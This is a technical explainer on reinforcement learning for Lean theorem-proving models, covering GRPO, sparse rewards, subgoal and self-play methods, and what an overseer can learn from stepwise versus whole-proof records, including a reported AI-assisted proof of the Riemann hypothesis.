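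For reinforcement learning, they chose about 4,500 theorems that the model could already prove in some attempts but not others. The model wrote 32 scripts for each theorem, and each script earned 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. The learning algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. The score is called the advantage. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, give the formula as

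Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where G is the number of attempts in the group, rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and std is the standard deviation.

Suppose the prover makes four attempts and only the first succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The calculation, using the population standard deviation, is:

- mean = 1/4 = 0.25
- standard deviation = √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) ≈ 0.433
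- advantage of the successful attempt = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- advantage of each failed attempt = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training then makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the successful script more likely and those in the failed scripts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. To keep the changes small, the objective stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, and a penalty helps keep the model close to the version that training started with.

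The group's mean acts as a critic by estimating how likely the prover is to solve the problem, so the developers don't have to train a second model. A success also gets a larger advantage on a hard problem than on an easy one. If only one of 32 attempts succeeds, that attempt's advantage is about +5.57, while each failure gets −0.18.

### Every token gets the same credit

The formula gives one number per attempt, and GRPO applies that number to every token in the attempt. Suppose that all four attempts at the earlier proof of n + k ≤ m + k begin with the same three correct tactics. The first attempt ends with `exact k_ih`, which is right, and the other three end with `exact h₀`, which is wrong. Comparing whole attempts is enough to locate the error here, because the shared tactics get +1.73 from the first attempt and −0.58 from each of the other three. These add up to zero, so if the scripts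 are equally long, training changes only the last line.

It works less well when the attempts differ from the beginning. Suppose the successful attempt is a single call to `linarith`, and the other three are the induction proof with the wrong last line. The tactic `induction k` now appears only in failed scripts, so training makes it less likely, although it was a sound first step. Similarly, a useless tactic in the only successful script gets the full +1.73. These errors may average out over many groups, but the prover needs more attempts to learn which tactics mattered. Kim and Yun's own method adds rewards for individual tactics to the GRPO score.

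Reinforcement learning contributed much less to V1.5 than training on accepted proofs did. The scores below are for 128 attempts per problem.

| Stage of training | miniF2F test | ProofNet test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.7% | 9.7% |
| After training on accepted proofs | 50.4% | 15.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 18.2% |

Xin, Ren and colleagues found that the improvement from reinforcement learning persisted as they allowed more attempts. They concluded that the model had gained new abilities rather than becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve. On miniF2F, though, the improvement at 128 attempts was about three problems. The team got a larger improvement by combining the model with a tree search, which raised its best miniF2F score from 60.2% to 63.5%.

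### When the verdict teaches nothing

If all the attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so no attempt has an advantage over another and the prover learns nothing from the group. The same is true if they all succeed. If the prover solves a problem in 5% of attempts, the chance that a group of four contains no success is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so most of the computation on that problem would produce no learning.

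The next table shows how often a group contains both successes and failures, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of 4 with mixed results | Groups of 32 with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 5% | 19% | 81% |
| 50% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 19% | 81% |

**Larger groups** are the simplest remedy, and V1.5 used groups of 32. These require eight times as many proof attempts as groups of four, but they help a lot on a problem with a 5% success rate. On a problem with a 0.1% success rate, 97% of groups of 32 still produce no signal.

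**Choosing problems of moderate difficulty** makes better use of the same computation. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), Ji, Liu and colleagues kept only the problems that their starting model solved one to four times in eight attempts. They then trained on groups of 24 attempts per problem. At a success rate of one in eight, only about 4% of these groups would contain no success. Their learning algorithm, DAPO, a relative of GRPO, also leaves out any group whose attempts all got the same verdict.

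This filter has to be strict, and it left one of their two models with 3,800 problems and the other with 1,700. It also goes out of date as the prover improves. Ji and colleagues recorded a growing number of problems that the prover solved in every attempt, which no longer taught it anything. Selection also keeps only problems that the prover can already solve sometimes, so it discards the hardest ones first, even though the prover has the most to learn from them.

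**Breaking such problems into parts** can let the prover learn from them. Suppose a proof needs five lemmas, and the prover can prove each one in 30% of attempts. If the lemmas are independent, it will prove all five in one script in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of attempts, and 93% of groups of 32 attempts will contain no success. If each lemma is a separate training problem, almost every group will contain both successes and failures.

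### DeepSeek-Prover-V2: subgoals and a reward for following the plan

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) builds its training around this idea. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, first works out a proof in ordinary language. It then writes a Lean outline made of `have` statements, which introduce intermediate claims, and puts `sorry` where each claim's proof should go. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters tries to fill the gaps one at a time, and can use earlier claims as hypotheses. If it fills every gap, the proofs combine into a complete proof of the original theorem.

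The outlines served two purposes in training. First, the team turned every claim into a new theorem for expert iteration, both with and without the earlier claims as hypotheses. Second, the team selected problems that the small prover had failed to solve as a whole, but for which it had proved every part. They combined each assembled proof with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to make a few hundred examples of a plan followed by a matching proof. The final prover, with 671 billion parameters, learned from these examples before reinforcement learning.

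Splitting problems up worked well even without the larger prover. DeepSeek-V3 and the small prover together solved 90.2% of miniF2F's validation problems, and the finished 671-billion-parameter model raised this only to 91.0%. But the team had used these problems in training, so the figures measure how well the method collects proofs rather than how well it handles new problems.

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 scripts for each of 256 problems. Lean checked the finished scripts, and the main reward was again 1 or 0. But the scripts often departed from the plan the model had just written, so early in training the team added a consistency reward, which penalized scripts that left out any planned `have` statement.

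The consistency reward depends on the form of the script, not on whether Lean accepts it, so a correct proof that took a shortcut instead of following the plan would score lower than one that followed it. Ren and colleagues report that the added reward improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps, but they don't say by how much. A plan with separate lemmas may be easier for the model to complete reliably than an improvised proof, even if a shortcut is sometimes better.

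### STP: a prover that sets its own problems

Subgoals can only come from problems that somebody has already stated. *STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover; Dong and Ma, 2025) has a language model invent new problems. As conjecturer, the model proposes theorems, often variants of known ones. As prover, it attempts both these conjectures and the original training problems, and learns from its accepted proofs by expert iteration.

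The conjecturer learns from its earlier conjectures that the prover could barely prove. A conjecture that the prover always proves is too easy, and one that it never proves may be false or too hard. As the prover improves, difficult conjectures become easy, so the conjecturer has to propose harder ones. Lean's verdicts train both roles. Each verdict shows whether the prover's script worked, and the share of accepted scripts for a conjecture shows how hard the conjecture was.

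STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large set of problems translated into Lean. The previous best result from expert iteration was 13.1%. With 3,200 attempts per problem, it solved 65.0% of miniF2F's test problems and 23.9% of ProofNet's.

The conjecturer isn't rewarded for covering mathematics evenly. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures tended to cluster around a few topics even when STP started from varied statements, and the constantly changing training data made learning unstable. Self-play doesn't require a prover that writes whole proofs. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes an earlier system, Minimo, that learned from scratch by pairing a conjecturer with a prover that guides a tree search.

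### Long reasoning before the script

In 2025, whole-proof provers began to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before the final proof. *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) introduced one of the first such provers, trained with reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model. It writes blocks of informal reasoning mixed with fragments of Lean, and then a complete script.

Project Numina is one of the two groups behind Kimina-Prover. Li (2025), a Numina cofounder, described the model's aim in a talk as flattening a proof search into a single chain of reasoning. The model can try an approach, find a flaw and start again within its own text, but it has to detect the flaw without Lean's help.

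The developers first taught the model this format with about 20,000 examples written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. During reinforcement learning, the model could still lose the format, which Li calls "format collapse". Lean checks only the final script, so its verdict doesn't directly reward the model for connecting its reasoning to the script. The team therefore filtered out attempts whose reasoning contained no tactics or didn't cover the final script, and randomly dropped some failed attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's consistency reward addressed a similar problem.

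Long reasoning also makes the credit problem worse. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can work with or without reasoning, and its largest version's results on the miniF2F test problems show both the drawback and the benefit of reasoning.

| Mode | Average tokens per attempt | 32 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 762 | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| With reasoning | 6,752 | 82.4% | 88.9% |

When the prover reasons before writing a script, one verdict covers about nine times as many tokens. If the script is correct, GRPO reinforces all the reasoning before it, including any false claims and dead ends. Yet the prover solved more problems with 32 reasoned attempts than with 8,192 short ones, even though the short ones used about 29 times as many tokens in total. Part of this gap may come from the extra stage of reinforcement learning that the reasoning mode went through.

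Kimina-Prover solved 52.9% of the same problems with one attempt each and 80.7% with 8,192. Li reports that its scores improved as its outputs grew longer during training, and that larger models did better, a trend that earlier provers had not clearly shown. With 1,024 attempts, the full model solved 77.9%, compared with 70.8% for a 7-billion-parameter version that learned from it.

*Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) achieved similar results with much smaller models. According to *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter version solved 84.6% of miniF2F with 32 attempts, slightly more than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 88.1%, or 90.4% when it could revise its scripts using Lean's error messages.

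Goedel-Prover-V2 also addresses two difficulties with learning from verdicts. Its developers generated training problems of gradually increasing difficulty, which keeps some problems within the prover's reach. They also averaged models to counteract a loss of diversity during training. A prover that learns from its own successes can come to write nearly the same script each time, and 32 copies of one script are no more likely to include a valid proof than a single copy.

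### Why whole-proof generation spread

Whole-proof generation is simpler to run than a stepwise search. Language models need specialized chips, while proof assistants run on ordinary processors. In stepwise proving, the model and the proof assistant may have to wait for each other after every tactic. Baldur's developers could generate all their scripts first and check them later on cheaper machines.

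Sampling whole scripts also makes better use of the specialized chips. The attempts are independent, so the model can write many in parallel. It also reads the theorem and any background material once per proof instead of once per step. First and colleagues estimate that 64 Baldur samples took about 35 seconds, compared with 216 seconds for the earlier stepwise search on the same hardware. Their 35-second estimate excludes the time Isabelle spent checking proofs.

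The method also suits the way developers already train language models. A complete proof is a piece of text, so a model can learn to write it by predicting the next token, as it did in pretraining. The same text can include informal reasoning, which lets the model use what it learned from ordinary mathematical writing. For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover reused methods built for general reasoning models, with Lean's verdict as the reward. By contrast, AlphaProof and HTPS needed a purpose-built tree search and a critic.

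By 2026, developers often used whole-proof models as parts of larger systems. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that splits a problem into lemmas and samples scripts for each from the small version of Goedel-Prover-V2. After each failure, a simple statistical model estimates whether another attempt is worth its cost, based on the number of failures so far, how similar the failed scripts are, and how varied Lean's error messages are. On 85 PutnamBench problems, this reduced the cost of reaching the same accuracy by 28.9% on average.

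## What can an overseer observe in each regime?

The two regimes differ mainly in what an overseer can learn about failed attempts and in how early the overseer can step in. For successful proofs, an overseer can learn mostly the same things in both. A stepwise search can record thousands of labelled goals, while the developers of a whole-proof prover may keep only one verdict per script, but Lean can rerun an accepted script and display every state along the way.

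### The records side by side

Suppose a stepwise prover has run the first three tactics of the proof that n + k ≤ m + k. The remaining goal is identical to the induction hypothesis, `k_ih`, and the prover tries three tactics on it. Lean rejects `exact h₀`. It accepts `exfalso`, which leaves the unprovable goal "False", and `exact k_ih`, which finishes the proof. A whole-proof prover, meanwhile, writes three scripts that share their first three lines and end with these same three tactics. The two overseers could keep these records:

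| Record | Stepwise prover | Whole-proof prover |
|---|---|---|
| Finished script | The tactics on the successful path | The accepted script |
| Intermediate states | Lean returns them during the search | Lean can regenerate them from the script |
| Failed tactics | Each rejected tactic, with the goal it failed on | The errors Lean reports for each rejected script |
| Abandoned branches | Accepted tactics whose goals the search never proved | Other scripts for the same theorem |
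| Critic estimates | One number per goal, if there is a critic | Usually none, though the share of accepted scripts gives one number per theorem |
| Natural-language reasoning | Usually none | Often thousands of tokens in recent provers |

In this example the records contain almost the same information. Because the three scripts start identically, the overseer could merge them into a tree with three branches at the last goal. Longer scripts are less likely to match in this way. If one attempt uses induction on k, another uses induction on n and a third calls `linarith`, they never try two tactics on the same goal after the first line. A stepwise search tries several tactics on every goal it expands, so its record is better evidence of which choice went wrong.

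A critic's estimate is a prediction about both the prover and the mathematics, so a low estimate may mean that the goal is false or that it is true but too hard for this prover.

The natural-language reasoning is the only record that might explain why the prover chose a step, and Lean does not check it. A model could wrongly write that the theorem holds "by symmetry" and then prove it by calling `linarith`. Lean would accept the script even though the explanation the overseer reads is false.

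### Replaying a finished proof

Anyone with the script and a matching version of Lean and its libraries can recover the intermediate states. Lean's creator, de Moura, presents a finished proof about reversing lists this way, showing the remaining goal after each tactic. Replaying the induction proof of n + k ≤ m + k would produce the same four states whether a person, a stepwise prover or a whole-proof prover wrote it.

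This limits how useful the terms "white-box" and "black-box" are to an overseer. Kripner and colleagues use them to describe the access a prover has while it works, but an overseer can inspect the steps of a finished proof in either case. Their tool, LeanTree, converts finished proofs into trees of goals and tactics on a large scale, and its dataset includes proofs written by DeepSeek-Prover-V1, a whole-proof prover. It also records each step's distance to the end of the proof, which is the kind of label needed to train a critic to predict how many steps remain.

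The conversion takes some work because one line of Lean can contain several steps. For example, a single `exact` tactic in Mathlib's complex analysis files contains a nested block with three rewrites. LeanTree separates the nested block and gives it its own goal. It also splits up `cases` tactics that contain the whole proof of each case. The number of steps in a proof therefore depends partly on how finely the tool divides it, and a reward per step would depend on that too.

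A rejected script yields less because Lean can show the states before the first error, but the lines that depended on the failed tactic have none. Replay also can't show what would have happened if the prover had chosen differently. Finding out requires running other tactics from the recovered states, which amounts to starting a stepwise search.

Replaying a proof also doesn't let the overseer intervene while it is being written. If a stepwise prover mistakenly opens with `exfalso`, the overseer can abandon that branch before the prover continues it. A whole-proof prover may write hundreds of lines after the same mistake before Lean checks anything.

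With earlier access, a planner can intervene before the proof is finished. Xin and colleagues add one to BFS-Prover-V2. The planner, a general-purpose model, splits the theorem into subgoals, and several copies of the prover search for a proof of the first one. When one copy succeeds, the others stop and they all move on to the next subgoal. When they all get stuck, the planner receives the list of subgoals proved so far and revises the plan, often by splitting the difficult subgoal further.

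### Does checking each step make a proof more trustworthy?

In ordinary mathematical reasoning there is a good case for checking the steps as well as the answer. It doesn't carry over directly to formal proofs, for the following reasons:

1. A correct final answer to a word problem can rest on bad reasoning.
2. An accepted formal proof cannot contain an invalid step.
3. Checking the steps can therefore expose errors behind a correct answer to a word problem, but there are no such errors to find in an accepted formal proof.
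4. When a formal proof fails, the bare verdict does not show where or why, whereas a record of the steps can.
5. So step feedback adds information about failed attempts, but no extra assurance that an accepted proof is correct.

A student who confuses area with perimeter will calculate the area of a rectangle with sides 3 and 6 as 2 × (3 + 6) = 18, which happens to be the correct area. A grader who looks only at the answer will mark this correct and, if the student is a language model in training, will reinforce the confusion.

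Lean's kernel checks the whole proof term, so an accepted term can't contain an invalid step. The script that produces the term may still contain tactics that failed. For example, BFS-Prover-V2's proof of one competition problem repeatedly uses `try omega`, which runs an arithmetic tactic and carries on if it fails. Failed tactics add nothing to the term, so they can't make it wrong.

The second premise depends on the kernel having checked the proof and on the kernel being sound. The 12 incorrect miniF2F proofs from Kripner's prover were accepted because the tool had skipped the kernel. The kernel might also have a bug. De Moura's answer is to run independent kernels, written in languages such as C++ and Rust, and to investigate whenever they disagree. Kernel checking and comparison between kernels both apply to the finished term, so they benefit a whole-proof prover as much as a stepwise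 one.

The fourth premise is true of a bare verdict, but Lean's error messages weaken it because they give the line of an error and its immediate cause. They can still miss an earlier mistake that Lean accepted. If a script opens with `exfalso` and then calls `linarith`, Lean reports an error on the second line, although the first line was the mistake. A stepwise search would give better evidence of the mistake, since every tactic it tried on `False` would fail while other tactics on the original goal led to a proof.

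**Useless steps** are one test of the conclusion. If the induction proof began by copying `h₀` under a new name, it would still be correct. Checking each step wouldn't expose the redundant tactic, because Lean accepts it like any other. NanoProof's method of deleting a tactic and rerunning the proof would expose it, but that method works on any accepted script, so it is no reason to prefer a stepwise prover.

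**Misstated theorems** are a more serious problem, and step feedback doesn't solve them either. Suppose the author meant to say that n < m implies n + k < m + k, but typed ≤ both times. All four tactics are valid and all the states are genuine, but the proof establishes a different theorem from the one the author intended. A careful reader might notice the ≤ signs in the states, but they are just as visible in the theorem's first line.

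The same issue arises with assumptions. On November 29, 2026, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked extension of Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis to further families of functions. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an independent check confirmed that the code builds and relies on exactly three declared outside axioms, which stand for theorems from the literature. Somebody still had to confirm that those axioms match the published theorems, because checking the tactics can't establish that.

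### What an accepted tactic certifies

An accepted tactic is locally valid, meaning that proving the new goals would prove the old one. The new goals may still be unprovable, as can happen after `exfalso`.

In an example from de Moura, the starting goal is the false statement that reversing the list [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 3]. He runs the simplifying tactic `simp [reverse]`, which Lean accepts, and the new goal is "False", as it is after `exfalso`. But `simp [reverse]` correctly worked out the reversed list and exposed a false statement, whereas `exfalso` turned a provable statement into an unprovable goal. An overseer who saw only the new goal would blame both tactics equally, so the overseer also needs to know whether the old goal was provable.

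HyperTree Proof Search (HTPS) checked local validity more thoroughly than most systems. Lample and colleagues called the kernel after every tactic because tactics sometimes generate incorrect proofs that the kernel has to catch. After `induction k`, for example, the kernel would check a function that takes proofs of the two subgoals and returns a proof of the theorem.

A single check at the end would also have stopped a false proof of the theorem, but only after the search had wasted effort below the faulty step. It would have left some training data unchecked, because HTPS learned from proofs of subgoals even when it never proved the theorem above them. The extra calls therefore added assurance only about these fragments, since a final check would have covered complete proofs.

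### When goals cannot be judged separately

A system can often give each open goal its own label. Kripner and colleagues give the example of proving that n · m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0. Splitting each number into the cases "zero" and "one more than some number" gives four goals. They are independent, so a search can work on them in any order and an overseer can see which of them caused trouble. If the system treats all four as one state, the prover usually can't start on the last until it has closed the other three.

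Goals stop being independent when they share a metavariable, which is a hole in the proof that a later tactic will fill. One way to prove 2 ≤ 5 is to find a number in between. Applying the transitivity theorem `Nat.le_trans` leaves two goals, with the number still undecided:

- 2 ≤ ?m
- ?m ≤ 5

Suppose the next tactic closes the first goal, 2 ≤ ?m, by choosing 7 for ?m. Lean accepts it, since 2 ≤ 7, but the second goal, ?m ≤ 5, becomes 7 ≤ 5. A reward for closing goals would go to this tactic even though it made the second goal unprovable.

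Estimates from a critic can go wrong in the same way. Applying the theorem to the false statement 5 ≤ 2 produces the goals 5 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 2. Each is easy on its own, since 5 works for the first and 0 for the second. A critic that scored them separately could reasonably give both a value near 1, and their product would also be near 1. But no number satisfies both goals, so the true value is 0.

Lample and colleagues therefore looked for shared metavariables and split a state only where its goals were independent. LeanTree does the same. In the 2 ≤ 5 example, it would keep the two inequalities together until a tactic assigned ?m, then separate them. An overseer who rewards individual goals has to keep these groups intact, because a goal with an unassigned metavariable has no fixed meaning on its own.

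### How much information does the feedback carry?

Information theory gives a rough measure of how little one verdict can teach. If a script succeeds with probability p, the average information in its verdict, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An accept-or-reject verdict gives the overseer 1 bit of information on average when the success rate is 50%, but only about 0.08 bits when it is 1%. At the 1% rate, an acceptance carries 6.6 bits, but only one attempt in a hundred is accepted. Each of the other 99 verdicts carries about 0.015 bits, because the overseer already expected a rejection.

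A GPT-f search, by contrast, checks up to 128 × 32 = 4,096 tactics. For several reasons, the ratio of 4,096 to 0.08 does not show that the stepwise regime is tens of thousands of times more informative.

The first number is in checks and the second is in bits. A check provides a full bit only if the tactic was equally likely to pass or fail. The results also overlap. If a goal is false, for instance, the overseer learns little more from 32 failed attempts to close it outright than from one. A real search would therefore provide fewer than 4,096 bits.

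A verdict on a script shows whether the prover has proved the theorem, while a check on a tactic shows only whether Lean can run it. A search can collect thousands of those tactic results without getting any closer to a proof.

With the same number of tactics, a whole-proof prover could write 1,024 four-tactic scripts. At a success rate of 1%, their verdicts would carry about 83 bits in total, and about ten of the scripts would be finished proofs. Developers could learn more than those 83 bits by replaying the finished proofs to recover the states and reading Lean's error messages for the other scripts.

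Published budgets have the same mismatch. Xin and colleagues, comparing BFS-Prover-V2 with other provers, list a budget of 256 × 32 × 600 for InternLM2.5-StepProver and 8,192 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The first allows up to about 4.9 million tactics, while the second counts complete scripts, which can each be thousands of lines long.

The calculation supports only the more modest claim that, on hard problems, a bare verdict on one script provides almost no training signal, while a stepwise search gets at least some feedback from every attempt. How useful that feedback is depends on how well passing a local check predicts proving the theorem.

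### Can a person follow the proof?

Understanding a proof is a different problem for an overseer from knowing that it is correct. Xin and colleagues compare two proofs for a problem from the 1984 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The function f is defined on whole numbers by f(n) = n − 3 when n is at least 1000, and f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) when n is smaller. The task is to prove that f(84) = 997.

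DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote more than 2,000 lines to establish that f(1004) = 1001, then that f(1003) = 1000, and so on down to f(89) = 998 and finally f(84) = 997. BFS-Prover-V2 used one tactic instead, `simp [h₁, h₀]`, which makes Lean keep simplifying with the two halves of the definition.

Xin and colleagues credit the short proof to stepwise interaction, because a prover that sees the state can learn when a powerful tactic will work. That is plausible, but they present only two examples, both chosen to illustrate this advantage. A whole-proof prover could also write the same single line. BFS-Prover-V2's periodic retraining on cleaner proofs also favoured short ones.

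The short proof is easier to read but gives an overseer less information. The stepwise record for this problem contains only the theorem, one tactic, and the resulting state with no goals left, so an overseer who inspects every step learns only that `simp` worked. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's script is tedious, but a patient reader could check any line by hand.

The second example is a problem about three different whole numbers whose product is 2001. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's script is longer and explains more here. It lists the eight divisors of 2001 and goes through the cases, as a person might, while BFS-Prover-V2's proof splits off the smallest values of each number and leaves the rest to arithmetic tactics.

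Length is a separate problem in research mathematics. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that Claude turned Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, or about 100,000 lines for each of Wiles's 129 pages. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the growth, because Wiles could cite earlier results that the Lean version had to prove.

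The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no human version to compare it with. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any person to digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the code filled 175,188 files, only one of which contained comments.

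The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement, in which they certify "both the statement and the proof". They ran several independent checkers, including two with formal proofs that the checker cannot accept an incorrect proof. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the mathematician Daniel Litt called the result "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet.

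An overseer could replay all 17 million lines and recover every proof state. This complete record of the steps would hardly help anyone understand the argument, and it would not show how much of the code was unnecessary. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge's own assessment: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

ITHome describes a volunteer project that tried to remove the excess by deleting everything the final theorems did not refer to. This cut the code by only about 8%, and the result never compiled. Most of the excess was in material that the proof used but did not need.

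On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version with about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original. Sernau expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries, and then repackaged it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that a second version, written to be readable, has about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many. Both versions prove the same results as the original and passed independent checks. The final verdict was especially useful here because the team could rewrite almost everything without having to trust the rewriting.

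Explaining the proof to mathematicians has taken separate work. Root.cz describes an outline by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo that sets out the central argument in 15 steps, as well as two accounts in ordinary mathematical language, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI wrote much of both accounts, and at the end of November no independent person had reviewed either in full. Lean can't check that prose, so readers will have to judge the explanations for themselves.

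## Can a whole proof be rewarded step by step?

A whole-proof prover gets no feedback while it writes, but its developers can reward individual tactics afterwards because Lean reports where a rejected proof first fails. Kim and Yun trained two provers with this kind of reward. The one that benefited more solved about three more of miniF2F's 244 test problems than it did when trained only on whether Lean accepted the whole proof, and it gained little or nothing on ProofNet. Their control experiments suggest that much of the miniF2F gain came from something other than distinguishing valid steps from faulty ones.

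### From one verdict to a score for each tactic

Kim and Yun kept GRPO, which scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem, and added a second score for each tactic. After the prover writes its scripts, training proceeds as follows.

1. Lean runs each script and returns a verdict, the script's syntax tree and any error messages.
2. A program lists the tactics in the order in which they begin in the text.
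3. Each tactic gets a score:
   - 1 if Lean accepted the script;
   - d₁ = −0.05 if Lean rejected the script and the tactic comes before the first error;
   - d₂ = −0.10 if Lean rejected the script and the tactic contains the first error or comes after it.
4. The program subtracts the share of the group's attempts that Lean accepted. The result is the tactic's process advantage.
5. The program adds the process advantage to the ordinary GRPO advantage at the tactic's first token. All other tokens get the GRPO advantage alone.

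The subtraction in step 4 adjusts for difficulty. If most attempts at a problem succeed, the share is high, so the tactics in a failed script lose more than they would on a hard problem.

Kim and Yun call the rule for d₂ first-error propagation. They argue that the model wrote everything after the first error as a continuation of a faulty script, so those tactics can't belong to a valid line of reasoning. The rule is too strict for a proof with independent parts. For example, `induction k` leaves two goals, and a mistake in the case k = 0 doesn't affect the other case. The rule still scores every tactic in the second case as an error.

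The reward goes on a step's first token because that token is usually the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`. The choice of tactic largely determines what the rest of the step can look like and what subgoals the step leaves.

### One success in four

Take four attempts at the proof that n + k ≤ m + k, all beginning with the same three correct tactics. One ends with `exact k_ih`, and Lean accepts it. The other three end with `exact h₀` and fail on that line. The share of accepted attempts is 0.25, so the process advantages are:

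- every tactic in the successful script: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- the three valid tactics in each failed script: −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30
- the faulty last tactic in each failed script: −0.10 − 0.25 = −0.35

GRPO's own advantages for this group are +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Adding the two gives these totals:

| Token | GRPO | Process | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a tactic in the successful script | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
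| Any other token in the successful script | +1.73 | none | +1.73 |
| First token of a valid tactic in a failed script | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| First token of the faulty tactic in a failed script | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |
| Any other token in a failed script | −0.58 | none | −0.58 |

Valid tactics in failed scripts therefore still get a penalty. It is only slightly smaller than the penalty for the faulty tactic.

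The method can discourage steps that belong to the successful proof. Under plain GRPO, the advantages of the shared opening cancel out if the scripts are equally long. The process advantages of each shared tactic instead add up to 0.75 − 3 × 0.30 = −0.15, because the tactic's average score is (1 − 3 × 0.05) / 4 = 0.2125 and the program subtracts 0.25. Training therefore makes the three correct tactics slightly less likely. This happens whenever successful and failed attempts share a valid opening.

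The last line shows a limit of rewarding only the first token. Both versions of the line begin with `exact`, so the process advantages apply to the same token whether the script continues with `k_ih` or `h₀`. Only the GRPO advantage, which covers every token, can train the prover to choose the right hypothesis.

### When every attempt fails

Kim and Yun's method makes the most difference when all four attempts fail, which is common on hard problems and gives plain GRPO no training signal. The share of accepted attempts is then 0, so the valid tactics get −0.05 and the rest get −0.10.

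All of these scores are negative, but a tactic with a small penalty can still become more likely if the alternatives score lower. Suppose the model opens with `induction k` 75% of the time and with a tactic that fails immediately 25% of the time. Of its four attempts, three open with `induction` and one with the other tactic, and all four fail. The average score for the opening is 0.75 × (−0.05) + 0.25 × (−0.10) = −0.0625. Training shifts probability towards choices that score above the average, so `induction` becomes more likely. If all four attempts had opened with `induction`, the group would have no worse opening for comparison, and training would make `induction` less likely.

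Partial credit is worthwhile only if failed scripts contain useful parts. *MathAdv* (2026), which compares successful and failed Lean proofs, reports that many of the failures begin with a reasonable mathematical idea but break down because they omit a necessary step, use an unsuitable tactic, cite a lemma that doesn't exist, or repeat themselves without making progress. The first-error rule can separate a sound opening from an unsuitable tactic or an invented lemma, but it can't detect repetition, since Lean may accept every repeated step.

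Kim and Yun gave Lean 15 seconds to check each script, and a script that took longer got 0 for both its outcome and its tactics. In a group with no successes, 0 is better than −0.05, so a script that timed out would score higher than one whose tactics were almost all valid.

### Results on miniF2F and ProofNet

Kim and Yun started from two provers with 7 billion parameters each: the prover from STP, the self-play system, and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that they had trained on 500,000 of STP's proofs. Both write Lean code without reasoning in ordinary language. For reinforcement learning, they drew 10,000 problems at random from STP's data and had the prover make four attempts at each. A run took about 22 hours on four GPUs.

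These are the scores with 64 attempts per problem, with standard deviations:

| Training | STP, miniF2F | STP, ProofNet | DeepSeek, miniF2F | DeepSeek, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 19.1% ± 0.4 | 57.2% ± 0.2 | 17.7% ± 0 |
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 57.9% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 | 57.4% ± 0.4 | 17.6% ± 0.8 |
| Outcome and tactic rewards | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 | 57.8% ± 0.4 | 18.5% ± 0.3 |

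The clearest gain was on miniF2F, where adding tactic rewards raised STP's score from 57.9% to 59.2%. The increase is about three problems, more than twice the standard deviation of either score. DeepSeek's gain on the same benchmark is a single problem, which is within the error bars.

On ProofNet's 186 test problems, STP's score rose from 17.4% to 18.6% with 32 attempts, a gain of about two problems, and did not improve with 64. DeepSeek gained one or two problems. The new reward matched or beat outcome-only training in every comparison, and Kim and Yun describe the improvements as consistent, but most of the differences are too small to show that the new reward helps.

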